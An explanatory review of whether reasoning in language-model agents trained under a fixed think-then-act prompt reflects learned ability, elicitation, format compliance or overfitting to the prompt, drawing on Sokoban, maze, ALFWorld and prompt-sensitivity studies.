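# Does reasoning produced by a fixed think-then-act prompt show learned ability or tuning to the prompt?

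## Think-then-act prompts and the ways a score can rise

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The model only reads and writes text. The software around it shows the model a situation, finds an action in the model's reply, carries it out in a game or other task world, called the environment, and shows the model the result. Many developers instruct the model to write its reasoning first and its action second, each in a marked place, which is the think-then-act format. They then often train the model under the same instruction by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with a numerical score. Scores usually go up, but it is hard to tell whether the model has become better at the task or only better at the task as this one prompt presents it.

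### How an agent takes a step

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares, is a common test. Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking by Doing*, trained agents on a text version, with P for the player, B for a box, G for a goal, # for a wall and a dot for empty floor. A very small level in that notation might look like this:

```
#####
#P..#
#.B.#
#..G#
#####
```

The model reads the map and writes that the box has to go one square right and one square down, and that the player can push it right only from its left side. Then it writes an action, "move down; push right". The software runs the two commands and returns a new map, with the box against the right-hand wall. The model reasons again, writes "move up; move right; push down", and the level is over. The text in the thinking part is called the reasoning trace. It does not move anything in the puzzle, but it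 stays in the model's context on later turns and can affect its later actions.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) prints its think-then-act loop in about a page of code. At each step, the program fills in a prompt template with the instructions, the possible actions, the latest observation and the recent actions, sends it to the model, and looks for an action in the reply.

Shu and colleagues build the opening prompt from three parts, and use it in Sokoban, in a maze and in a small taxi game.

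| Part | In the Sokoban prompt | In the maze and taxi prompts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | The same |
| Environment description | The aim of the game, a key to the symbols, the current map, the available commands | Different text for each game |
| Output instructions | Reason inside "think" tags about the current state, earlier actions and the next step; then put commands inside "action" tags | The same |

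The template is the fixed text around the task, including the output instructions. A uniform prompt has the same structural parts in every environment, as the prompt here does. On every turn after the first, the model receives only the environment's feedback and the same output instructions.

### Where the format came from

The format grew out of work on prompts in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. When the example gave only the final answer, a model answered 27 to a question about a cafeteria's apples, but with the worked example it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 9. The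 prompt brought out an ability that was in some sense already there, without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Researchers call this elicitation, a term that also covers light training with the same effect.

When Wei and colleagues had the models give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did no better. Reasoning before the answer helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

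*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) brought written reasoning to agents. It treated a thought as an action that adds to the text the model reads next but does not change the environment. One of its tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical goal is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The model's weights again stayed fixed, and the model followed hand-written examples that mixed thoughts, actions and observations. In ALFWorld the model could choose when to write a thought, whereas the later tagged format requires one in every turn.

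The template that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero contained no examples. In a few sentences, it told the model to think first and then answer, with separate tags for the reasoning and the answer (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The developers kept the template bare so that they could watch what kind of reasoning developed without suggesting its content. They began with a base model, which had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

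DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered questions and had no environment to act in. Agent researchers replaced the answer in its prompt format with an action. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for ALFWorld and for ScienceWorld, a text world of elementary science tasks, with almost identical closing instructions in both. Prompts of this general kind are still in use. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (November 2026) trains agents on one-box Sokoban with a prompt that calls for step-by-step reasoning.

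### What the training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of better attempts more probable and that of worse ones less probable. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's score with the group's average.

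An outcome reward is a score for solving the task, whatever the reasoning looked like. Xu and colleagues use the barest version, which is 0 on every turn until the last and then 1 for success or 0 for failure. Their tasks can run past 30 turns, so one number at the end credits or blames everything the model wrote along the way, useful or not. Shu and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by the share of actions that had any effect:

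reward = outcome × (actions that changed the state ÷ all actions)

If solving a level is worth 1, an agent that solves it in ten actions, two of which only bumped into walls, earns 0.8.

A format reward adds to a model's score when its output is in the required form, or subtracts from it when it isn't. Shu and colleagues subtract a little for an invalid action. DeepSeek added a reward for the proper tags to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. Suppose each is worth one point, and a model starts with 30 percent of its answers right and 40 percent of its outputs in the right tags. Its average reward is 0.7. If it learns only to use the tags every time, the average rises to 1.3. A curve of total reward is therefore poor evidence of how well the model does the task. Success rate is better evidence, though format can affect that too.

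Neither reward depends directly on whether the reasoning is sound, so a muddled trace that happens to precede a winning move gets the same credit as a careful one. The rewards also don't depend on how the model would behave under a different prompt. Training makes successful text more probable *given the prompt*, and the template is part of the prompt in every attempt.

### Two things people mean by prompt-specific tuning

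"Tuning to the prompt" can mean that the people who wrote the prompt may have fitted it to each environment, with hints, examples or phrasings that happen to work there. ReAct is a clear case. For each of the six types of task in ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote three example solutions and made six prompts by choosing and ordering two of the three. Average success across the six was 57 percent, with 48 percent for the worst set of prompts and 71 for the best. The model's weights were identical throughout, so changing the examples alone changed success by up to 23 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to the close resemblance between the examples and the task at hand, and reports that even synonyms in the examples could disturb the results.

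Software can also do this fitting. Zhang and colleagues tested methods in which a language model rewrites an agent's prompt or code based on the agent's scores and past attempts. Methods that gained about 8 points on a set of six environments gained only about 3 when the researchers applied one method to all 36, which suggests that what helps in one environment often helps little in another.

The same phrase can also mean training the model's weights to fit a fixed prompt. This may cause prompt overfitting, where the trained model does markedly worse when the template changes but the information stays the same.

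Showing that a prompt was not fitted to the games does not rule out that the model's weights were fitted to the prompt. Shu and colleagues offer the sameness of their prompt as a sign of generality, and they plainly did not rewrite its structural parts for each game. A sentence like "You are a helpful assistant" also contains no hint about Sokoban. But training can make a model dependent on a plain sentence as well as on a clever one. If anything, using the same prompt throughout increases the exposure. Each training batch holds 256 attempts, each attempt may at first run to 30 turns, and the output instructions are repeated every turn. The model may therefore process the same paragraph up to 7,680 times in one batch, with no other phrasing for comparison. Whether it comes to depend on that wording is an empirical question that the plainness of the prompt does not settle.

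### Four explanations of a higher score

An agent's success rate can rise after training under one template for at least four reasons, and a single training run can involve all of them. The reasons matter most to people who plan to use the model under a different prompt, as most people who build on a model will.

The model may have learned a new ability. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a player has to see the danger before pushing. Shu and colleagues show a level on which a model trained to write its whole plan at once traps a box for good, while their agent, trained by acting and seeing the results, clears a path first and solves the level. Their agent solved 78.57 percent of levels of the training difficulty, against 3.29 percent for the starting model before this training. If the agent has learned to foresee traps, that skill concerns boxes and walls, so it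 should mostly survive a change of template. The example cannot prove that the skill is new, though, because the starting model might also have avoided the corner if the problem had been put to it differently.

That possibility is the elicitation explanation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2 percent with no template and 0.0 percent under DeepSeek's think-then-answer template. A training run that began under that template could gain 38 points by recovering what the model could already do, and its published curve would look as if the model had learned mathematical reasoning. Some of the zero may reflect answers in the wrong form, which a single score can't easily distinguish from a failure to reason. An elicited ability is still useful, but a user might have obtained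 it without training by deleting a few lines of the prompt, and a new prompt could hide it again.

Following the format more reliably can raise even a score that counts only task success, because the software can only carry out an action it can find in the reply. Suppose a task has ten turns and one unreadable reply ends the attempt. A model that gets the tags right 90 percent of the time will complete all ten turns in about 35 percent of attempts (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 99 percent reliability, the figure is about 90 percent. Success could therefore more than double even if the model chose its moves no better than before. A user whose own software expects commands in another form may lose much of this gain.

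*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Its success on direct commands, such as putting a particular cup on a particular table, rose from 0.6 to 76.3 percent. On tasks where an agent must notice without being told that an object is too heavy and ask a partner for help, success rose only from 1.5 to 5.5 percent. Learning to write valid commands would produce a pattern like this, because direct commands require little else. But the model probably learned more than that, since its success on tasks that require finding the right tool also rose, from 1.8 to 45.0 percent. Even so, anyone who saw only the direct-command results would have badly overestimated what the model had learned about its surroundings.

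Last, the model may have become tuned to the prompt's wording. For example, a Sokoban agent might succeed on 80 percent of levels under its training prompt. A developer could then write a second prompt that keeps the rules, the map and the commands, but renames the tags, rewords the output instructions and moves them above the map. This is a held-out template if nobody used it in training or in choosing which model to keep. If success drops to 50 percent under the new prompt, even though the model had a fair chance to produce readable commands, then 30 percentage points of the original score depended on the training template. The 80 percent figure is accurate only for people who copy the training prompt exactly. Everyone else gets 50 percent, and they can't learn this from a score measured only under the training prompt.

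## The claim that one plain prompt across environments shows generality

In November 2025, Shu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Peking University and the AI company StepFun posted a study on improving what they call world model reasoning in a language model, which means working out in advance how an environment will respond to a series of actions. Other researchers had pursued this by making the model fill in set fields on every turn, such as the current state and a prediction of the next one. Shu and colleagues thought such fixed patterns keep a model from finding better strategies of its own, and they describe their method in the abstract as one that "liberates the model from structured reasoning". Their argument about the prompt, which appears in an appendix, depends on their use of the same instructions in three different games.

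### Training on three games

The standard Sokoban levels are 7-by-7 grids with two boxes. The software builds each level backwards from a solved position, so every level has a solution. The mazes are 11-by-11 grids in which the player starts in a corner and the goal is as far away as possible. In the taxi game, the agent drives on a 5-by-5 grid with walls, picks up a passenger and drops them off at a destination.

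The starting model was Qwen3-8B-Own, an in-house version of the open model Qwen3-8B that the researchers had fine-tuned on private data. Their full method, WMAct, adds two things to ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns. One is the reward that shrinks when actions have no effect. Shu and colleagues introduced it because their agents were solving levels by brute force, with long lists of moves that often did nothing. The other is a falling limit on the number of turns. At regular intervals during training, the software looks at recent attempts and sets

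new limit = (average number of turns + largest number of turns) ÷ 2

If recent attempts averaged 6 turns and the longest took 30, the limit drops to 18. If the average then falls to 4 and the longest attempt uses all 18 turns, the next limit is 11. The agent can try things and see what happens early on, but as the limit falls it has to do more of its planning before it acts.

The researchers also trained two kinds of agent for comparison. A whole-plan agent writes its full solution in one reply and gets no feedback along the way. An interactive agent plays over several turns, but without the scaled reward or the falling limit. At test time, every agent had to solve the level in a single reply, including those that had trained with feedback. The test used 256 new levels per game, and the researchers averaged eight runs. The success rates, in percent, were:

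| Agent | Sokoban | Sokoban, larger map | Sokoban, three boxes | Maze | Larger maze | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.29 | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 5.60 |
| Whole-plan training | 49.12 | 2.34 | 0.35 | 75.04 | 26.51 | 38.92 |
| Interactive training | 64.21 | 41.26 or 46.83 | 46.83 or 41.26 | 83.74 | 36.52 | 39.16 |
| Full method | 78.57 | 52.68 | 49.90 | 88.14 | 50.59 | 62.16 |
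| Public Qwen3-8B, no further training | 16.41 | 4.60 | 1.17 | 63.67 | 17.76 | 9.38 |

Two cells hold alternatives because the paper's main table and another table list the interactive agent's scores on the harder Sokoban tasks in opposite orders. The accompanying text is consistent with 41.26 for three boxes. On standard Sokoban, the scaled reward alone raised the interactive agent's score from 64.21 to 73.68, and the falling limit added the rest of the gain.

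Shu and colleagues then tested the Sokoban-trained agent on eight general benchmarks unrelated to pushing boxes. Its score on HMMT25, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 63.44 to 68.49. The other seven scores rose by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

### The argument in the appendix

The appendix describes the system prompt and the output instructions as "held strictly identical and un-engineered across all three distinct environments". Shu and colleagues take this uniformity to demonstrate the generality of their approach. It ensures, they write, that the method's effectiveness "relies on the explicit reasoning structure rather than domain-specific prompt tuning". They conclude that the varied thinking patterns in their example traces "are not hard-coded but emerge as learned capabilities". Laid out as steps, the argument is:

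1. The structural parts of the prompt are identical in all three games, and un-engineered.
2. Therefore the agents' success does not come from tuning the prompt to each game.
3. Therefore the thinking patterns are abilities that the agents learned.

This claim is partly right. Nobody fitted the output instructions to each game, which removes a real worry, given how much hand-picked examples mattered in ReAct. It also means that training an agent on a fourth game takes little prompt-writing.

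The conclusion in step 3 needs much more evidence than the absence of a pattern from the game-specific hints, because the shared instructions may still request that pattern, or the model may have been able to produce it before training. In a single sentence, the appendix describes the patterns as both learned and "directly elicited" from the demands of each environment, although elicitation and learning are rival explanations of the higher score.

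Other developers make a similar argument from plain prompts. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents on code and other tasks with a minimal system prompt that sets out no workflow, so that the model can "discover best practices during training". The plain prompt is good evidence that the developers did not dictate the practices, but it doesn't show which ones the model discovered and which it already had and merely used more often.

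### What the shared instructions ask for

The output instructions, about a hundred words long, tell the model to "analyze the current state, reflect on your previous actions, and plan your next step". The caption under the example maze traces uses nearly the same words, approvingly describing the trained agent's ability to "analyze the current state, reflect on recent moves", and adjust its strategy. An agent's reflection on its recent moves is poor evidence of anything that emerged from the maze when the prompt already included an instruction to reflect.

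The content of the agent's reflections could still be new. A general instruction can't include the observation that a particular box will get stuck against a particular wall, so an agent that starts to make such observations reliably has probably learned something. To show this, the researchers would have to compare traces from before and after training. For each game, the appendix instead pairs one trace from a whole-plan agent with one from the full method, and both agents had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

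The bare template in *DeepSeek-R1*, by contrast, gives no advice about how to reason. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" more often while checking its own work. Nobody had requested this, so it is a clearer example of reinforcement learning strengthening a pattern. The pattern may not have been new, though, since Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning.

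The uniformity claim doesn't cover the environment descriptions, which have to differ from game to game and contain nearly everything specific that the agent needs to know. The Sokoban text separates commands that push a box from commands that only move the player. The taxi text states that a pickup in the wrong place "will incur a penalty" and that one symbol means the taxi and passenger share a square but the passenger "has NOT been picked up yet" (capitals in the original). People often add capitals like these after watching a model make the same mistake several times. Shu and colleagues don't report whether that happened here, or how many drafts the descriptions went through. The printed prompts therefore show that the output instructions weren't tuned to each game, but the descriptions may have been.

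In the abstract, the method frees the model from structured reasoning, but in the appendix, its success relies on "the explicit reasoning structure". The most charitable reading is that "structure" in the abstract means compulsory fields with a reward for filling them in well, while in the appendix it means a pair of tags and a loose instruction. The appendix would then be claiming that the method's success depends on the tags and the instruction, and testing that would require training another agent without them.

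Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *VAGEN*, one of the structured methods the abstract alludes to. They trained models that take images as input on five tasks, including Sokoban, under five rules for the thinking part. Models trained to leave it empty averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 is best. The average was 0.67 with free reasoning in any form, and 0.76 with required fields for the current state and the predicted next state. The models and tasks differed from those in *Thinking by Doing*, so the numbers don't apply directly to that paper, but they make it unlikely that the request to analyze, reflect and plan had no effect on the agents trained under it.

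### A uniform prompt can still be a tuned one

"Un-engineered" could mean that nobody adapted the prompt to a particular game, or that nobody worked on its wording at all. Using the same prompt in every game shows only the first. A developer could try fifty versions of the output instructions, keep the one with the best average score across three games, and then truthfully report that all three used the same prompt.

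*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) shows that changing one sentence in a shared prompt can change an agent's scores. Rodionov built an agent on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran it with the same code and prompts on unfamiliar visual games, text labyrinths and practical command-line tasks. He then changed one instruction in all three environments to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small program would then prompt it to continue. The average score on the visual games rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points, depending on the underlying model and its reasoning-effort setting. Labyrinth scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, and the command-line results barely changed.

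Both versions of that agent are equally uniform across games, but they get different scores. The new sentence contains no facts about any of the games. Part of its effect may come from leading the agent to use more computation. Rodionov's experiments can't separate this from better use of information. He uses "environment-agnostic" to mean that an agent's implementation stays the same across environments, not that it does well in all of them.

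Other evidence suggests that the wording of a game prompt usually matters. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a test of language models on video games, reports that scores can vary by more than one standard deviation even among prompts already refined by hand. The benchmark therefore includes a program that searches for a better prompt for each game. Shu and colleagues report results for only one version of their output instructions, so the wording affects their scores by an unknown amount at both the start and end of training.

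### Whether the ability was new

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) made almost the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion. They added "Let's think step by step" to questions from twelve varied datasets. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a harder set. There was no such gain on common-sense questions. Like Shu and colleagues, they stressed that a single prompt had worked across many tasks without adaptation. They concluded that the model already had broad reasoning abilities that a prompt could bring out.

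Kojima and colleagues must have been right about that, since nobody had trained the model between the two measurements. One prompt's success on many tasks can therefore reflect an ability the model already had, and it can't by itself show that training created one. Kojima and colleagues also tried other wordings, which *Thinking by Doing* did not. Among nine phrases meant to encourage reasoning, accuracy on MultiArith ranged from 45.7 to 78.7 percent. A phrase about the earth being round, which they class as misleading, lowered it to 9.3 percent, below the score with no added phrase. Someone who had tested the model only with that phrase would have concluded that it could hardly do arithmetic.

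The starting score in *Thinking by Doing* is probably the least reliable number in the study. Before reinforcement learning, the in-house model solved 1.95 percent of the standard mazes, while the public Qwen3-8B solved 63.67 percent. Yet the in-house model scored 85.10 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. It would be odd if a model that good at mathematics couldn't solve small mazes when a closely related model solves most of them.

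Perhaps the private fine-tuning damaged whatever the model needs for reading maps. Perhaps it taught the model to put answers in some other form, so that the software couldn't find the commands, or perhaps the model kept reasoning until it ran out of room. Because the test allows only one reply per level, the possible effect of unreadable answers is easy to work out:

success = share of replies the software can read × share of those that solve the level

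If the starting model could solve mazes as well as the public one whenever its reply was readable, it would score 1.95 percent if about 3 percent of its replies were readable (0.0195 ÷ 0.6367 ≈ 0.03). Most of the rise during training would then have come from learning to answer in the right form. Shu and colleagues don't report the share of readable replies, so the calculation shows only how low that share would have to be for this explanation to hold.

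The choice of baseline affects the apparent gain much more in the maze than in Sokoban. Training raised the in-house model's maze score by 86 points, but its final score is only 24 points above the public model's. In Sokoban, training added 75 points, and the final score is 62 points above the public model's. The case for a new ability is therefore much stronger in Sokoban, but even there it isn't conclusive, since a different prompt might have raised both untrained models' scores.

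Shu and colleagues report a result that points to abilities a model had before the training. They tried the same kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older public model that had solved none of the Sokoban or maze levels. With the in-house Qwen3 model, practice over several turns had gradually improved its success in a single reply. The researchers call this internalization, because the model seems to have absorbed what it learned from the feedback. The older model did not show this. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of reflection, self-correction and foresight, and suggest that a model may acquire these patterns in earlier training on mathematics or code.

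That explanation is plausible, but it fits badly with the appendix. If this training works only on models that can already reflect, it is hard to count reflection among the things the training produced. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which prior ability mattered. But the same training method and games produced different results in the two models, so something about the models themselves must have contributed.

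### One prompt and three agents

The benchmark results list Sokoban-trained, maze-trained and taxi-trained versions of WMAct, so the researchers appear to have trained a separate agent for each game. The games share the template and the training method, but "generality" also suggests a single agent that can cope with many games.

It helps to write the success rate as S(e, p, w), where e is the environment, p is the template and w stands for the model's weights. Let p₀ be the template used in training. The main results are then:

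- S(Sokoban, p₀, weights trained on Sokoban) = 78.57
- S(Maze, p₀, weights trained on Maze) = 88.14
- S(Taxi, p₀, weights trained on Taxi) = 62.16

Every line uses the same template and pairs an agent with the game it trained on. The researchers also enforced the think-then-act format during testing. Testing whether the Sokoban agent depends on the wording of its prompt would require S(Sokoban, p₁, weights trained on Sokoban) for some new template p₁. Testing whether one agent can handle several games would require a quantity like S(Maze, p₀, weights trained on Sokoban). The study reports neither. More lines of the same kind would add evidence that the training method works widely, but would not show how any agent performs under p₁.

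Three games chosen in advance are limited evidence even about the method, a problem researchers recognized long before language-model agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a platform for testing whether one learning algorithm could play many Atari games. It warned of method overfitting, in which the designers' choices come to suit the games they test on. Its remedy was to adjust the algorithm on a few games and then run it on unseen ones, ideally only once. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers followed this advice inconsistently. Some chose their settings using results from the entire collection of games, then reported results from the same collection.

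*Thinking by Doing* has a mild version of this problem. It compares three intervals for updating the turn limit, and its headline score of 78.57 comes from the interval that did best on Sokoban. The choice can't have mattered much to that score, because another interval gave 77.73. If the paper uses the same interval for the maze and the taxi game, those two games are a fair test of it. They are a fair test of the output instructions only if someone settled the wording before seeing results from either game, and the paper doesn't report when that happened.

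*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark designed around this concern, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The official evaluation gives every model the same system prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and offers no advice on how to think. The developers say they use a single prompt to make results comparable between models. For evidence of generality, they rely on keeping 110 of the 135 games private.

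They also describe harnesses, meaning software and instructions that surround a model, that hired researchers built with three of the public games in view. With one harness, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game. In another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. A paper that happened to include only games like the first could have reported an identical setup throughout and excellent results, and its readers would not have known that the setup could fail in other games.

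### Evidence that a shared prompt cannot explain

The better evidence in *Thinking by Doing* comes from comparisons between agents. If two agents are trained and tested with the same template, the template alone can't explain why one does better. The interactive agent and the full method almost certainly shared a template, since the paper describes the full method as the interactive one plus two additions. The full method's higher score on standard Sokoban, 78.57 compared with 64.21 for the interactive agent, therefore comes from what those additions did during training.

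Shu and colleagues never state outright that the whole-plan agent trained under the same instructions, and those instructions suit it poorly. It writes only one reply, so it has no previous actions to reflect on, and asking it to plan the "next step" is an odd way to request a complete solution. If it did use that prompt, the wording may have held it back during training; otherwise, the comparison changes the prompt as well as whether the agent interacts. Interactive agents also practise the output format many times in each attempt, so they may simply have become more reliable at it.

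The harder levels make that last explanation less likely. When the Sokoban map grew from 7-by-7 to 10-by-10, the whole-plan agent fell from 49.12 to 2.34 percent, while the full method fell from 78.57 to 52.68. Tags are no harder to write on a larger map. An agent might run out of room for its output before reaching its commands, but that would be a fault in how it plans. So the agents that trained with feedback seem to have learned something about Sokoban that still applies when the map size changes, at least while the prompt stays the same. The full method's advantage over plain interactive training on these levels is smaller and less clear. With three boxes, it is either 3 or 9 points, depending on which of the paper's two tables lists the scores in the right order.

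The general benchmarks are further from the training prompt. A mathematics problem doesn't include the Sokoban rules or the movement commands, so tuning to the training prompt alone wouldn't explain better scores on it. Across eight benchmarks and three separately trained agents, 23 of 24 scores rose, mostly by small amounts, and the other fell by a tenth of a point. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because all three agents are compared with the same eight scores from the starting model. If the starting model scored low by chance on one benchmark, all three agents would look better there, but this would have to happen on several benchmarks to produce the whole pattern.

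These benchmark gains are evidence that some of what changed in training was not specific to the prompt. They don't show how well the Sokoban agent would play under different instructions, since a model can improve at mathematics and still depend on familiar wording in the game. The gains also can't be attributed to the new method in particular, because the benchmark table includes no agent from whole-plan training or plain interactive training, and either might have gained the same five points on HMMT25.

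## Changing the format on models that receive no further training

Researchers can measure how much a score S(e, p, w) depends on the prompt template p by changing only p and keeping the environment e and the model's weights w fixed. The model learns nothing between the two measurements, so any difference larger than chance comes from the prompt.

### Punctuation and spacing

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details that a human reader would barely notice, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples before each question. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and on several tasks the gap was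 over 70. In one task, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B had to sort short passages into four types. It got 4.3 percent right when the words "passage" and "answer" had colons after them, and 82.6 percent when they didn't. Random guessing would get about 25 percent, so the lower score doesn't measure what the model knew.

Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also had wide gaps. In a search of 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. The effects were also hard to predict. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, the same rate as if the three formats were put in random order. A developer can't count on finding a good format through a series of small improvements.

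### What made ReAct work

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati applied the same approach to agents in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. A ReAct prompt for ALFWorld, the simulated household, contains two solved examples in which thoughts alternate with actions. The researchers altered the examples in one respect at a time and left the test tasks as they were. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

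| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with generic encouragement | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
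| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Alternating between thought and action doesn't seem to be what helped. All three OpenAI models did 17 to 20 points better when all the thoughts in the examples came at the start, and Claude did only slightly worse.

The content of the thoughts apparently mattered for Claude, the strongest model in Verma and colleagues' study. When the examples contained lines like "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", Claude's success fell from 56.6 to 30 percent, or 16 fewer of its 60 test tasks solved. The OpenAI models did about as well with such lines, which fits Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the thoughts matters little.

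The collapse in the last row is the study's main result, and it supports the claim that ReAct's scores depend on examples that closely match the task. Verma and colleagues infer that the models imitate the examples instead of reasoning. But the collapse may also partly reflect unfamiliarity with the command format, because the prompt contains little besides the examples to show how commands are written. A model that has to put a soap bottle somewhere, but has seen only examples of examining objects under a lamp, may never have seen a "put" command. Invalid commands were common. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40 percent of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku produced no valid actions, so the researchers left it out.

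*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) is a later version of the study that added GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-8B and a simulated online shop. Its conclusions were the same.

### Newer models and more lenient scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when the researchers counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. When they instead had a second language model check whether Gemma-2's written replies matched the correct answer, Gemma-2's accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation across templates of about half a point.

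Results from Sclar and colleagues also suggest that the effect of a format change depends on how answers are scored. A single small change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24 percent of cases when the software checked for the exact answer at the start of the reply, and in 11 percent when it compared the probabilities of the permitted answers.

Average scores can stay steady across templates even when the results on individual questions change, though. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52 percent of the 50 questions. On the rest, whether it was right depended on the template. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling didn't cause these differences.

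*EconEvals* (2025) reports an even smaller effect from a comparison of 36 versions of a prompt on six large models. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in scores, while the prompt version explained 0.3 percent. But the versions differed only in the names of the people mentioned, which would probably matter less than an output instruction, and the score measured how patient the models' choices were, not how well they did a task.

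*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats prompt sensitivity as unsolved and reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid phrasings that are new to them. One of its figures, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, released in 2023. Newer models probably vary less between prompts on ordinary questions, at least on average.

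It is less clear that this helps agents, because their replies aren't judged leniently. Software that looks for a command between two tags will reject a correct move written in an ordinary sentence. That rejection is a measurement error in a study of what a model knows, but in a game the agent does lose its turn.

### Minimal and rich prompts in games

Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, tested prompts in BabyAI, a small grid world with instructions like "go to the purple ball". They used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and never changed its weights. One agent chose its actions with a single prompt. A second agent had one part that described the scene and another that chose the action. Each success rate below is a percentage of 120 attempts. In these results, the single-prompt agent had only one step of history.

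| Task | Single prompt, minimal | Single prompt, rich | Two-part, minimal | Two-part, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 81 | 96 | 95 | 100 |
| Pick up an object | 3 | 82 | 94 | 96 |
| Open a door | 4 | 48 | 49 | 54 |
| Pick up one object, go to another | 4 | 62 | 51 | 69 |
| Put one object next to another | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With the single-prompt agent, switching from the minimal to the rich prompt raised the average from 18.5 to 57.7 percent. Giving the agent 16 steps of history narrowed the gap, with averages of 29.3 percent for the minimal prompt and 58.5 percent for the rich one. Wording is only part of the cause of these large effects, because the rich prompt also includes information that the minimal prompt lacks about what counts as success in each type of task and what the agent can and can't see.

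The minimal prompt also wrongly describes the "pick up" command as picking up the object "below you". In this game the object has to be directly in front of the agent. The prompt then recommends "toggle", the command for opening doors, for interacting with an object the agent wants to pick up. An agent that followed this advice would fail to pick things up, and the single-prompt agent failed at this 97 percent of the time.

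Fernandes and colleagues credit the two-part design for the second agent's steadier results. They describe its minimal prompt as the one that comes with the benchmark, but in the version they print, the command picks up the object "in front of you", and the advice about "toggle" is gone. With that prompt, the two-part agent succeeded at picking things up 94 percent of the time. Splitting the agent in two may well have helped, but correcting a few words in the prompt probably did too.

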